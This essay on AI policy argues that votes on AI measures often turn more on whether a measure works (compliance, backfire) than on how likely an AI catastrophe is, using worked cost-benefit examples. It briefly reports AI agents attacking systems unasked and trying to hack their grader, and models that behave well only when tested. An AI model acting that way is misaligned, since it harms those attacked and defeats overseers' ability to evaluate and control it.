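# How large is the risk from AI, and would the proposed measures reduce it? Two disputes in AI policy

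## What are the two disputes?

Arguments about AI policy usually treat two disputes as one. The first is about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how bad it would be. The second is about whether a particular law, agreement or safeguard would make one less likely. Suppose two legislators have to vote on a bill that would require a licence for training the most powerful AI systems. Both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One votes for the bill because she expects the few companies that can train such systems to obey it. The other votes against it because he expects the companies to move the work to a country with no such law, where nobody will check it. More debate about the 10% would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether the bill would work.

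In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said publicly, within days of each other, that AI development needed to slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The obstacles to a slowdown were competition at home and with China, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. The executives' agreement left open what a slowdown would consist of and who would stick to it.

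The disputes concern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* takes this definition from an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. A frontier developer is a company at the forefront of building these models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, for example in a cyberattack or by making a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm from a system that its makers can no longer steer or stop. The expert report covered in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* classifies it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability.

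### The size of the risk

The size of a risk depends on the probability p that a stated catastrophe happens within a stated period and the loss L if it does. Online, p is often called "p(doom)", and people give figures for it without defining doom. *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024) repeats a warning from the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa: "A probability estimate is meaningless if the event is not well defined."

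The ambiguity matters because human extinction, an AI takeover that leaves people alive, and a future that loses all its value are different events. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post that reprints a thread by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks their probabilities are quite different and calls this the biggest problem with the term "p(doom)". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts median forecasts of extinction at around 5%, and the chance of wider catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control "significantly higher". So if one legislator's 10% refers to extinction and the other's to any permanent loss of control, they disagree, and the one who means extinction is much more worried.

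The period matters just as much. A 10% risk within ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% by 2100 is about 0.14% a year and leaves far more time to wait for evidence. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with training and a record in forecasting, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). The two groups disagreed even though they were answering the same question.

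A probability also needs a baseline, meaning the course of events it assumes, including any policies that would exist anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns about the "default trajectory of AI development". Someone who has the same view of the technology but expects governments to step in would give a lower figure. Yudkowsky similarly says that people should want "action-conditional doom", the probability given what people go on to do.

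An estimate of a risk may be low only because it assumes that people will act to reduce it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with a large asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone were certain that engineers would divert it, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but somebody would still need to divert it. Astronomers can leave human action out of their estimate. That isn't possible for AI, which wouldn't exist without human action, and companies work on making their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. Probabilities can still help a legislator, who needs to consider only what happens if a particular bill fails, not a world without any safety work. The reader therefore went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

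A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die of which one has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, but the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. The brief advises policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may answer these questions very differently.

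### The effect of a measure

A measure is anything people adopt to reduce the risk, such as a law, an international agreement, a company's own practice or a technical safeguard. To find its effect, we compare a future with the measure to one without it. Let e be the share of the baseline probability that the measure removes. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a licensing law and 6% with it, e is 0.4. If the law increases the risk, e is negative.

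The baseline includes what companies would do anyway, so it shifts when their practices change. Amodei proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. A law requiring such access would therefore change little at those two companies while they keep their commitments. Most of its effect would have to come from developers that have not made this commitment, or from holding Anthropic and OpenAI to theirs if they later want to abandon it.

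The size of e depends first on the measure's tractability, r, which is how much it reduces the risk from those who comply. A rule could place evaluators in every frontier developer's offices, and every company could comply fully. But r would still be low if the evaluators missed a model that behaves well only when tested, or if they found the fault but had no power to delay the release.

Enforceability, k, is the share of the relevant activity that can be made to comply with the measure. Tom Wheeler (2026) raises this problem in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objecting that the Trump administration's accord with AI companies leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The investor George Soros takes the threat from AI seriously, but he thinks the incentives to cheat are so strong that rules would have to be globally enforceable. In Project Syndicate's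 *The AI Apocalypse?*, he calls that goal "unattainable". A legislator who agreed with him could fear a catastrophe and still vote against a measure because it couldn't be enforced.

Backfire, b, is the risk added by reactions to a measure, again as a share of the baseline probability. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives the standard example: safety rules in one country put its developers at a disadvantage and may push the work to less cautious jurisdictions, and software moves more easily than factories do. If the work continues abroad just as it would have at home, it has escaped the law, which lowers k. Backfire includes only the extra danger that arises because the new host is laxer than the old one.

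As a rough rule, then, e = k × r − b. In an example with invented numbers, both legislators accept that a licence halves the risk from any developer that complies, so r is 0.5. The supporter expects 90% of the work to comply and no bad reactions. Her e is 0.45, so the law would cut the risk from 10% to 5.5%. The opponent expects 30% to comply, and expects the work that leaves to add a fifth of the baseline risk. His e is 0.15 − 0.20, or −0.05, so the law would raise the risk from 10% to 10.5%. The rule holds only if danger is spread evenly over the work, which is unlikely. If the 10% that the supporter expects not to comply belongs to the most reckless developer, it may carry most of the danger, in which case her 0.45 is far too high.

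### Disagreements about values

Two people can agree on p, L and e and still vote differently, because they disagree about how much expense or lost benefit a reduction in risk is worth. Rinehart writes that if advanced AI reduces mortality, society should be willing to bear even large existential risks, and that he cares a lot about growth. Someone could accept all his forecasts and still disagree about how much risk society should bear. Values also affect L. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people count everyone who might otherwise have been born among the losses from extinction, which makes L so large that almost any p would justify almost any measure. No forecast can refute this way of counting, because it is a moral view.

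Values account for a small share of the disagreement about AI risk, at least on podcasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, and compared about 7,500 pairs of conflicting conclusions on existential risk. It looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. On average, 40.1% of these concerned cause and effect, 25.7% were forecasts and 11.1% were about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether failures would be recoverable.

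However, these guests were mostly arguing about how dangerous AI is, not voting on a bill that would cost money. Values probably matter more when people must decide how to share the costs. Koçak and colleagues compared Altman's views on jobs with those of the investor Ray Dalio and found four root disagreements. Two were about values, including whether a transition that is good on average calls for urgent policy.

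### The claim

The claim examined here is that many choices about AI policy depend more on the effect of measures than on the size of the risk. The strong form of the claim is that estimates of the risk rarely matter to policy. The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* comes close to saying this. It argues that if the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is even 1%, AI is already the most important existential risk, and that moving the figure anywhere between 1% and 99% would hardly change which projects deserve support. There is some anecdotal support for this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to over 10%, and *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* expresses doubt that any of his recommendations changed.

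The post's defence in the comments is weaker. According to one reply, cutting the risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, would multiply the expected value of the future by ten. That is true only of the second cut, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, a relative gain of 10%, so the starting level matters a great deal by this measure. Another commenter, who works on setting priorities, said that reliable risk estimates would be worth more than billions of dollars of risk reduction, because they can decide whether a measure is good or bad. For instance, whether to race for advanced AI depends on how the danger of an accident compares with the danger of a rival getting there first.

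Narayanan and Kapoor reach a position close to the strong form by a different argument. They think that forecasts of existential risk are far too unreliable for policy, and that governments should choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, disputes the premise about forecasts in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* and defends a role for such probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they expect these to increase existential risk, which is itself a confident judgment about what the restrictions would do. One reader asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Anyone who sets the risk estimates aside needs to answer that question.

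The moderate form, which is easier to defend, is that for many measures, though not all, beliefs about the effect matter more to the decision than beliefs about the size of the risk, once the risk is above a break-even level that depends on the measure's cost. Yudkowsky, who fears AI about as much as anyone, would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction than for their p(doom), since people with the same number can have very different pictures of how things work. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) disagrees with people in her own circle about whether too much regulation is a serious danger and whether a halt to AI development might last far too long. Steve Newman only partly supports the moderate form. In *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* he lists the feasibility of international cooperation among the factual questions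 beneath the policy debate, but he puts the scale and speed of AI's impact "first and foremost".

Others think the whole approach is evasive. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* criticizes policy language designed to work for everyone, whatever they believe about all-powerful AI. On this view, people who use such language reach common ground by no longer testing one another's claims about what AI will do.

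## When does each dispute change a decision?

A legislator's estimate of the risk matters to her vote only if a different estimate would make her vote the other way. The same goes for her estimate of a measure's effect. With a short calculation, she can find the point where her vote would change and see which of the two disputes she most needs to settle.

### The decision rule

Without the measure, a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L. The expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is pL. The measure removes a share e of the probability and leaves p(1 − e). It also costs C, which includes any benefits of AI that people lose or receive later because of it. The expected loss with the measure, including its cost, is p(1 − e)L + C. Adopting it makes sense if this total is below pL, which simplifies to:

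p × e × L > C

If e is positive, dividing both sides by eL gives the break-even probability, C/(eL). Suppose L is 10,000, and a licensing law costs 20 in the same unit and removes 13% of the risk. The break-even probability is then 20/(0.13 × 10,000), or about 1.5%. A legislator who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should both vote for this law, so their disagreement doesn't affect the result.

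If e is zero, the law costs 20 and achieves nothing. If e is negative, the law adds to the danger, and adds more the higher p is. No probability of catastrophe can justify the law in either case. So p and e aren't interchangeable, even though they multiply L in the same way, because a low p can make a helpful measure not worth its cost but only a negative e can make a measure harmful.

Splitting e roughly into k × r − b shows how easily that happens. Suppose the law removes 30% of the risk from developers who comply, so r is 0.3, and the cost stays at 20.

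| Compliance (k) | Backfire (b) | Effect (e) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02 | none |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should support the law in the first row and oppose it in the other two, even though her view of AI is the same in all three. In the second row, compliance falls to a third of its level in the first, but e falls to a thirteenth because backfire cancels most of the remaining benefit. The split is a simplification, partly because it treats k and b as independent. Stricter enforcement might raise both by making more companies comply and leading the rest to conceal more.

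### What it is worth to learn p or e

A legislator is usually unsure of both quantities and can't investigate everything. The value of information is how much better her decision would turn out, on average, if she learned one quantity before voting. It is zero if she would vote the same way whatever she learned. Nobody could learn p or e exactly, so the figures below are upper limits on the value of real research. They also assume that p and e are independent. This assumption often fails, because a person's fear of AI and her faith in a remedy can come from the same beliefs about the technology.

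The first example is a cheap measure that might backfire, with L = 10,000 and C = 20. She thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, so its average is 27.5%. She gives the measure a 60% chance of an effect of +0.2 and a 40% chance of an effect of −0.05, so its average effect is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.10. The expected net benefit of adopting the measure is therefore 0.275 × 0.10 × 10,000 − 20 = 255. Rejecting it yields 0, so she should adopt it. Each row below shows the expected net benefit of adoption after she learns one fact.

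| She learns that | Net benefit of adopting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| p is 5% | 0.05 × 0.10 × 10,000 − 20 = 30 | adopt |
| p is 50% | 0.50 × 0.10 × 10,000 − 20 = 480 | adopt |
| e is +0.2 | 0.275 × 0.2 × 10,000 − 20 = 530 | adopt |
| e is −0.05 | 0.275 × (−0.05) × 10,000 − 20 = −157.5 | reject |

If she learns p, she adopts the measure either way, and the average of 30 and 480 is the 255 she already expected, so learning p is worth 0. If she learns e, she has a 60% chance of gaining 530 and a 40% chance of rejecting the measure and getting 0. That averages 318, so learning e is worth 318 − 255 = 63, all of which comes from rejecting the measure when it would do harm.

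Now take a costly measure that everyone expects to help. L is still 10,000, but C is 50. The risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, so it averages 5.05%. The effect is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, so it averages 0.15. The expected net benefit is 0.0505 × 0.15 × 10,000 − 50 = 25.75, so again she should adopt the measure if she learns nothing more.

| She learns that | Net benefit of adopting | Best choice |
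|---|---|---|
| p is 0.1% | 0.001 × 0.15 × 10,000 − 50 = −48.5 | reject |
| p is 10% | 0.10 × 0.15 × 10,000 − 50 = 100 | adopt |
| e is 0.1 | 0.0505 × 0.1 × 10,000 − 50 = 0.5 | adopt |
| e is 0.2 | 0.0505 × 0.2 × 10,000 − 50 = 51 | adopt |

Learning p gives her an even chance of 100 or 0, which averages 50. She expects 25.75 without learning either p or e, so learning p is worth 50 − 25.75 = 24.25. Learning e is worth 0, because she adopts the measure whatever e turns out to be, and the average of 0.5 and 51 is still 25.75.

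These numbers are invented, and if e is 0.1, the costly measure's benefit exceeds its cost by only 0.5. But even if the measure cost 51 instead of 50, learning e would be worth only 0.25, while learning p would be worth 24.75. The result for the cheap measure is also fairly robust. If the lower of its two risk estimates were 1% instead of 5%, learning p would be worth 5 and learning e 59.

The effect of a measure matters more when the measure is cheap and people dispute whether it helps or harms. A duty to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities may be an example, since it costs little and the results could either alert outsiders to a danger or help attackers choose a model. The size of the risk matters more when a measure is expensive and almost certainly helps somewhat. Few people think a stockpile of protective equipment would make an engineered pandemic more likely, but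 how large a stockpile is worth buying depends on how likely the pandemic is.

The size of the risk in the coming year also affects whether to act now or wait. If a measure removes a fifth of the risk and L is 10,000, a year's delay loses an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 20 when a 10% risk is spread over ten years, but only 2.8 when it is spread over the years to 2100. Suppose that giving companies another year to prepare would reduce the measure's cost by 10. Waiting would then be right if the risk extends to 2100 but wrong if it falls within the decade, even though both legislators put the risk at 10% and agree about the measure's effect.

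### How much to spend

The economist Charles Jones has worked out how much a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. Extinction, if it comes, comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. She should keep spending until the last dollar buys as much expected future life as it would buy enjoyment today. If s is the share of income she spends, this condition becomes:

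s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of her life, measured in years of present consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. Jones takes 0.01 as a plausible lower bound for η and 1% as a benchmark for δ. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of GDP could be justified. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

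The full model splits effectiveness into two parameters. The first, φ, is the share of the risk that any amount of money could eliminate. The second, ξ, is the fraction of that share that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on it. With δ₀ for the risk if nobody spends anything and T for the length of the period in years, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly:

s ≈ φ × δ₀ × 120 − 1/(ξ × T)

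The 120 is again the value of life, lower than 180 because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because the model discounts the future slightly. The first term, φ × δ₀ × 120, is what society would pay to remove all the removable risk. The second term reduces that sum to allow for how little each dollar achieves. At Jones's baseline values of φ = 0.5, δ₀ = 1%, ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, the first term is 0.6 and the second is 0.2, so the approximation gives 40% of GDP. It is poor for shares that large. The exact solution is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, so e is about a third.

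The first term multiplies φ by δ₀, so an error in either has a similar effect on the best share. Quadrupling the initial risk, δ₀, from 0.5% to 2% raises the best share from 8.3% to 23.2% of GDP. Quadrupling the removable share, φ, from 0.2 to 0.8 raises it from 5.9% to 20.8%. Both increases are 14.9 percentage points. When the other effectiveness parameter, ξ, rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the best share rises from 7.2% to 15.8%, but at 0.8 it falls to 12.5% because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

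Spending nothing is best if the product of ξ, T and the first term is below 1. At the baseline this product is 3. It falls to 0.6 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk, and to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ ranged from 0 to 1, and the other main parameters varied too. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, but it was zero in 33.1%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, explains the zeros as cases in which the risk is negligible or the efforts would be ineffective. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero fell to 12.8%. The dispute about the size of the risk therefore matters for deciding how much to spend.

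However, neither effectiveness parameter can be negative, so money in the model can be wasted but can't make things worse. This leaves out the possibility that made e so important in the cheap case above. The model also doesn't specify what the money would buy. According to Gilson, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones's ideas include international controls like those on nuclear weapons and a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. These measures could have very different effects per dollar.

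Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, replied that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety is. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, but Jones assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks only how much to spend on safety. If a measure slows AI down, its cost includes delayed cures and growth, so the true C may be much larger than the budget.

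Even so, Jones's figures allow a break-even calculation that is less arbitrary than one with invented losses. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs a tenth of a year's GDP, and the loss L is about 120 years' GDP. If the programme has an effect of 0.13, as in the first row of the licensing table, the break-even probability is 0.1/(0.13 × 120), or about 0.64%. If the medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied to the coming decade instead of the years to 2100, the trained forecasters, at 0.38%, should reject the programme and the AI experts, at 3%, should support it. With an effect of 0.01, the break-even probability is 8.3% and both groups should reject the programme. The dispute over the probability p therefore changes the decision only in the first case, so one can't tell whether it matters without some idea of the effect e.

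### Can a higher risk make a measure less valuable?

In all these calculations L stays the same when p changes. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this is wrong for people who count future generations. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, its future is probably short, and a measure that gets it through the present century saves less.

Suppose that each century of human life has the value v and that each carries the same risk of extinction, h. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − h)/h. At a risk of 20% per century that is 4 centuries' worth, and at 0.1% it is nearly 1,000. Now suppose that a measure removes a share e of this century's risk and does nothing about later ones. It raises the chance of surviving the century by e × h. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth v/h. The value of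 the measure is therefore:

e × h × v/h = e × v

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. In the decision rule, a higher p brings a lower L, and their product stays the same. If the measure removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a share, a higher standing risk makes the measure less valuable. Taking a tenth of a point off the risk is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. Even if later centuries are more valuable than this one, a higher risk still doesn't make reducing it more valuable. If the value of each century grows by v, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half of v at a risk of 20% and 50 times v at 0.2%.

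A pessimist can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts for 20 centuries, the value falls to 3 centuries, and if it lasts for 50, the value is 0.1, the same as with no safe period at all. Similarly, someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives, should do a great deal to reduce that risk. But if the same daily risk lasts a whole year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does on Saturday, so she might do better to enjoy the day than to spend it trying to reduce the risk.

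Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety, such as growing wisdom or settlements in space. But he sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting one actor in charge of managing every other risk. That is a large omission for AI policy. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall argues that superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity has to get through only once, while nuclear war remains possible every year. He thinks one could reasonably assign a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival.

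Even the lower figure changes the result. By Thorstad's numbers, the measure is worth 160 centuries in the two-century version and 0.1 centuries if the high risk never falls. A 5% chance of the two-century version therefore contributes 8 centuries, about 80 times as much as the 0.1. The measure's value stays small only if one is extremely confident that lasting safety won't come. A commenter under Rendall's post complains that academic critics of this kind give too little weight to the chance that their model is wrong. But most of the argument now depends on the 5%, which Rendall admits is a subjective judgment.

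Other replies concern the constant risk. In the discussion of an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter couldn't think of anyone who runs a sustained daily risk like that, not even prisoners on death row. Another pointed out that technology drives the danger, so it makes little sense to guess the danger's path over many centuries without looking closely at the technology. Thorstad answered that he would like critics to write their alternatives down as models. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* notes that the framework Thorstad builds on can't represent anything shorter than a century, such as forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. That limits its use for judging a licensing law, which has to work within years.

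The argument may not matter much for most legislation, because the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify many measures. Jones's results don't depend on counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending against catastrophes. They add that democratic governments can't use the argument from the far future, since it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Thorstad accepts that his models do little to weaken the case for measures already justified by their benefits to people alive today. His models should worry those who support a very costly measure only for the sake of the distant future, and who believe that the risk is high and will stay high.

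### If the probabilities are unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can supply a usable p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but no such theory exists for losing control of an AI system. The third is personal judgment, which varies greatly. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the trained forecasters gave figures close to zero, at least a hundred times lower.

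A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would greatly overestimate one-in-a-million dangers, but telling the two apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts.

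This is a good reason not to treat 3% as a measurement. But the decision still depends on p, even though p is hard to estimate. The costly measure above has a break-even probability of 50/(0.15 × 10,000), or 3.3%, at its average effect. Anyone who votes against it because of its cost is acting as if the risk is below 3.3%, even if they never write down a number. For the cheap measure, the break-even probability is 2%. Both of the legislator's estimates are well above that, so the tenfold difference between them doesn't affect the decision. Judging whether a risk is above or below a threshold is easier than estimating it, and is sometimes enough to decide a vote.

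Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. C is negative for these policies because their other benefits outweigh their costs. The legislator can therefore decide without estimating p, but only if the policy doesn't add to the risk. Suppose that a programme to spread powerful AI models widely has economic benefits that exceed its costs by 20, but raises the risk of catastrophe by a twentieth, so that e is −0.05. With L at 10,000, the programme is worth having only if p × 0.05 × 10,000 is less than 20, so p must be below 4%.

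The two also liken arguments from an almost unlimited L to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Under the rule, as L grows, the break-even probability C/(eL) shrinks towards zero for every measure with a positive e, so the cost stops mattering and the decision depends only on whether e is positive. A person who thinks the stakes are nearly infinite should therefore worry about backfire more than anyone else, since a measure that adds slightly to the risk would be a disaster on the same scale.

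Their most distinctive argument is about legitimacy. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must first justify their numbers. Calculating expected losses can't settle this, because the argument is about what governments may do rather than which policy would have the best outcome. A supporter of restrictions could reply that developers impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, and that those people may reasonably reject the developers' optimism too.

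A more awkward reply is that estimates of effect may be no better grounded than estimates of risk. The same three tests apply. There are no past cases of a licence preventing, or failing to prevent, an AI catastrophe, and no theory connects inspections with the chance of losing control. Judgments of e therefore rest on intuition too, and nobody could check from results whether a law had moved the risk from 1% to 0.9% or to 1.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's own expectation that restrictions would backfire fails their tests as badly as any p(doom) does. This also counts against the claim that policy depends mostly on effect, because arguing about e doesn't help much in deciding how to vote if nobody can know e.

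Some parts of e can be known better than the whole, though. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because events soon show who was right and forecasters can build up a record. Compliance can be checked in a similar way. Within a few years of a licensing law, anyone could see how many developers had obeyed it and how many had moved abroad, and rules in other industries offer a comparison. But good evidence about k may not show whether e is positive or negative. In the licensing table, a legislator who knew for certain that 60% of the work would comply would still not know whether e was 0.13 or −0.02, because that depends on backfire.

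People who distrust all these numbers sometimes prefer to guard against the worst case. Lashkari raises the possibility of doing this in Jones's model by choosing the action whose worst outcome, over all the probabilities one considers plausible, is least bad. For the cheap measure, the worst case without it is a 50% risk, with an expected loss of 5,000. The worst case with it is the same risk and a backfire effect of −0.05, which gives 0.525 × 10,000 + 20 = 5,270. A legislator who follows this principle therefore rejects a measure that has an expected net benefit of 255. For the costly measure, the worst case is a loss of 1,000 without it and 0.09 × 10,000 + 50 = 950 with it, so she adopts it. She doesn't have to decide how likely the higher risk is in either case, but she does have to decide whether backfire is plausible.

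## Do people who disagree about the risk also disagree about policy?

Since 2025, prominent people with similar estimates of the risk from AI have supported different measures, and others with very different estimates have endorsed the same proposals. Their policy views therefore don't depend only on how large they think the risk is. But when people agreed on a measure despite different estimates, it was usually one that imposed little burden.

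### The argument over slowing down

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts online. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. About 100 million people saw the posts within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon then told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" (quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*).

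His former colleagues mostly accepted this. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act on human values and intentions). He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo concludes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the disagreement between Amodei and Coxon "was never about the facts".

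That goes too far, because Amodei is more hopeful than Coxon about what careful developers can achieve. But they share much of the fear, yet Coxon left the industry's leading company while Amodei published a plan for continuing to build AI more slowly.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of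 billions of dollars of damage.

His plan begins with the embedded evaluators described earlier. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Those governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments, and training would continue throughout.

Amodei had also changed his mind about what a slowdown would achieve. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from the ways today's models fail, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could "greatly reduce the risk". Both his p and his e for a slowdown therefore rose between 2023 and 2026, so we can't tell which did more to change his position.

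Other executives supported him but had different ideas about who should check the models. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted that monitoring and similar safeguards have "significant costs" but thought a slower pace was well worth them. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge a model and preferred to have competitors examine it for a week or two. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured a standards body, probably funded by the industry.

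Huamani, Huamani and Chan, TechRadar and Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported most of the objections below. Karpf (2026) published his own in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

| Objector | Objection | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | China would catch up, and the feared events "won't happen" | cost and risk |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Every company already has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely | risk |
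| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Market forces are enough, so no new laws are needed | risk |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | The warnings are "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook" | trust |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | A slowdown would freeze the leading companies' advantage | trust |
| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | A few companies in one country would write the rules | trust |
| Dave Karpf, commentator | The AI industry shouldn't police itself | trust |
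| Sandra Wachter, Oxford | The cooperation it requires is "highly unrealistic" | feasibility |
| John Strand, computer security | Nobody will slow down unless rivals do too | feasibility |

Zuckerberg and Huang disagree with Amodei about the size of the risk. They think that legal liability and customers already make companies careful, so the danger without an agreement is smaller than he believes. Trump is not persuaded that the danger is real, but even if he were, he could still refuse to slow down for fear of losing the lead to China. Amodei replied to the argument about China by saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

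Six of the nine objectors in the table don't rely on a low estimate of the risk, which supports the claim that the dispute over remedies matters more than the dispute over risk. But the count doesn't measure influence. Amodei's second step needs government support, so the president's doubts matter more than a professor's. The count also depends on whom journalists chose to quote, and people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Olson notes that investors expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $2 trillion within days of the essay, and companies that oppose a slowdown also have money at stake.

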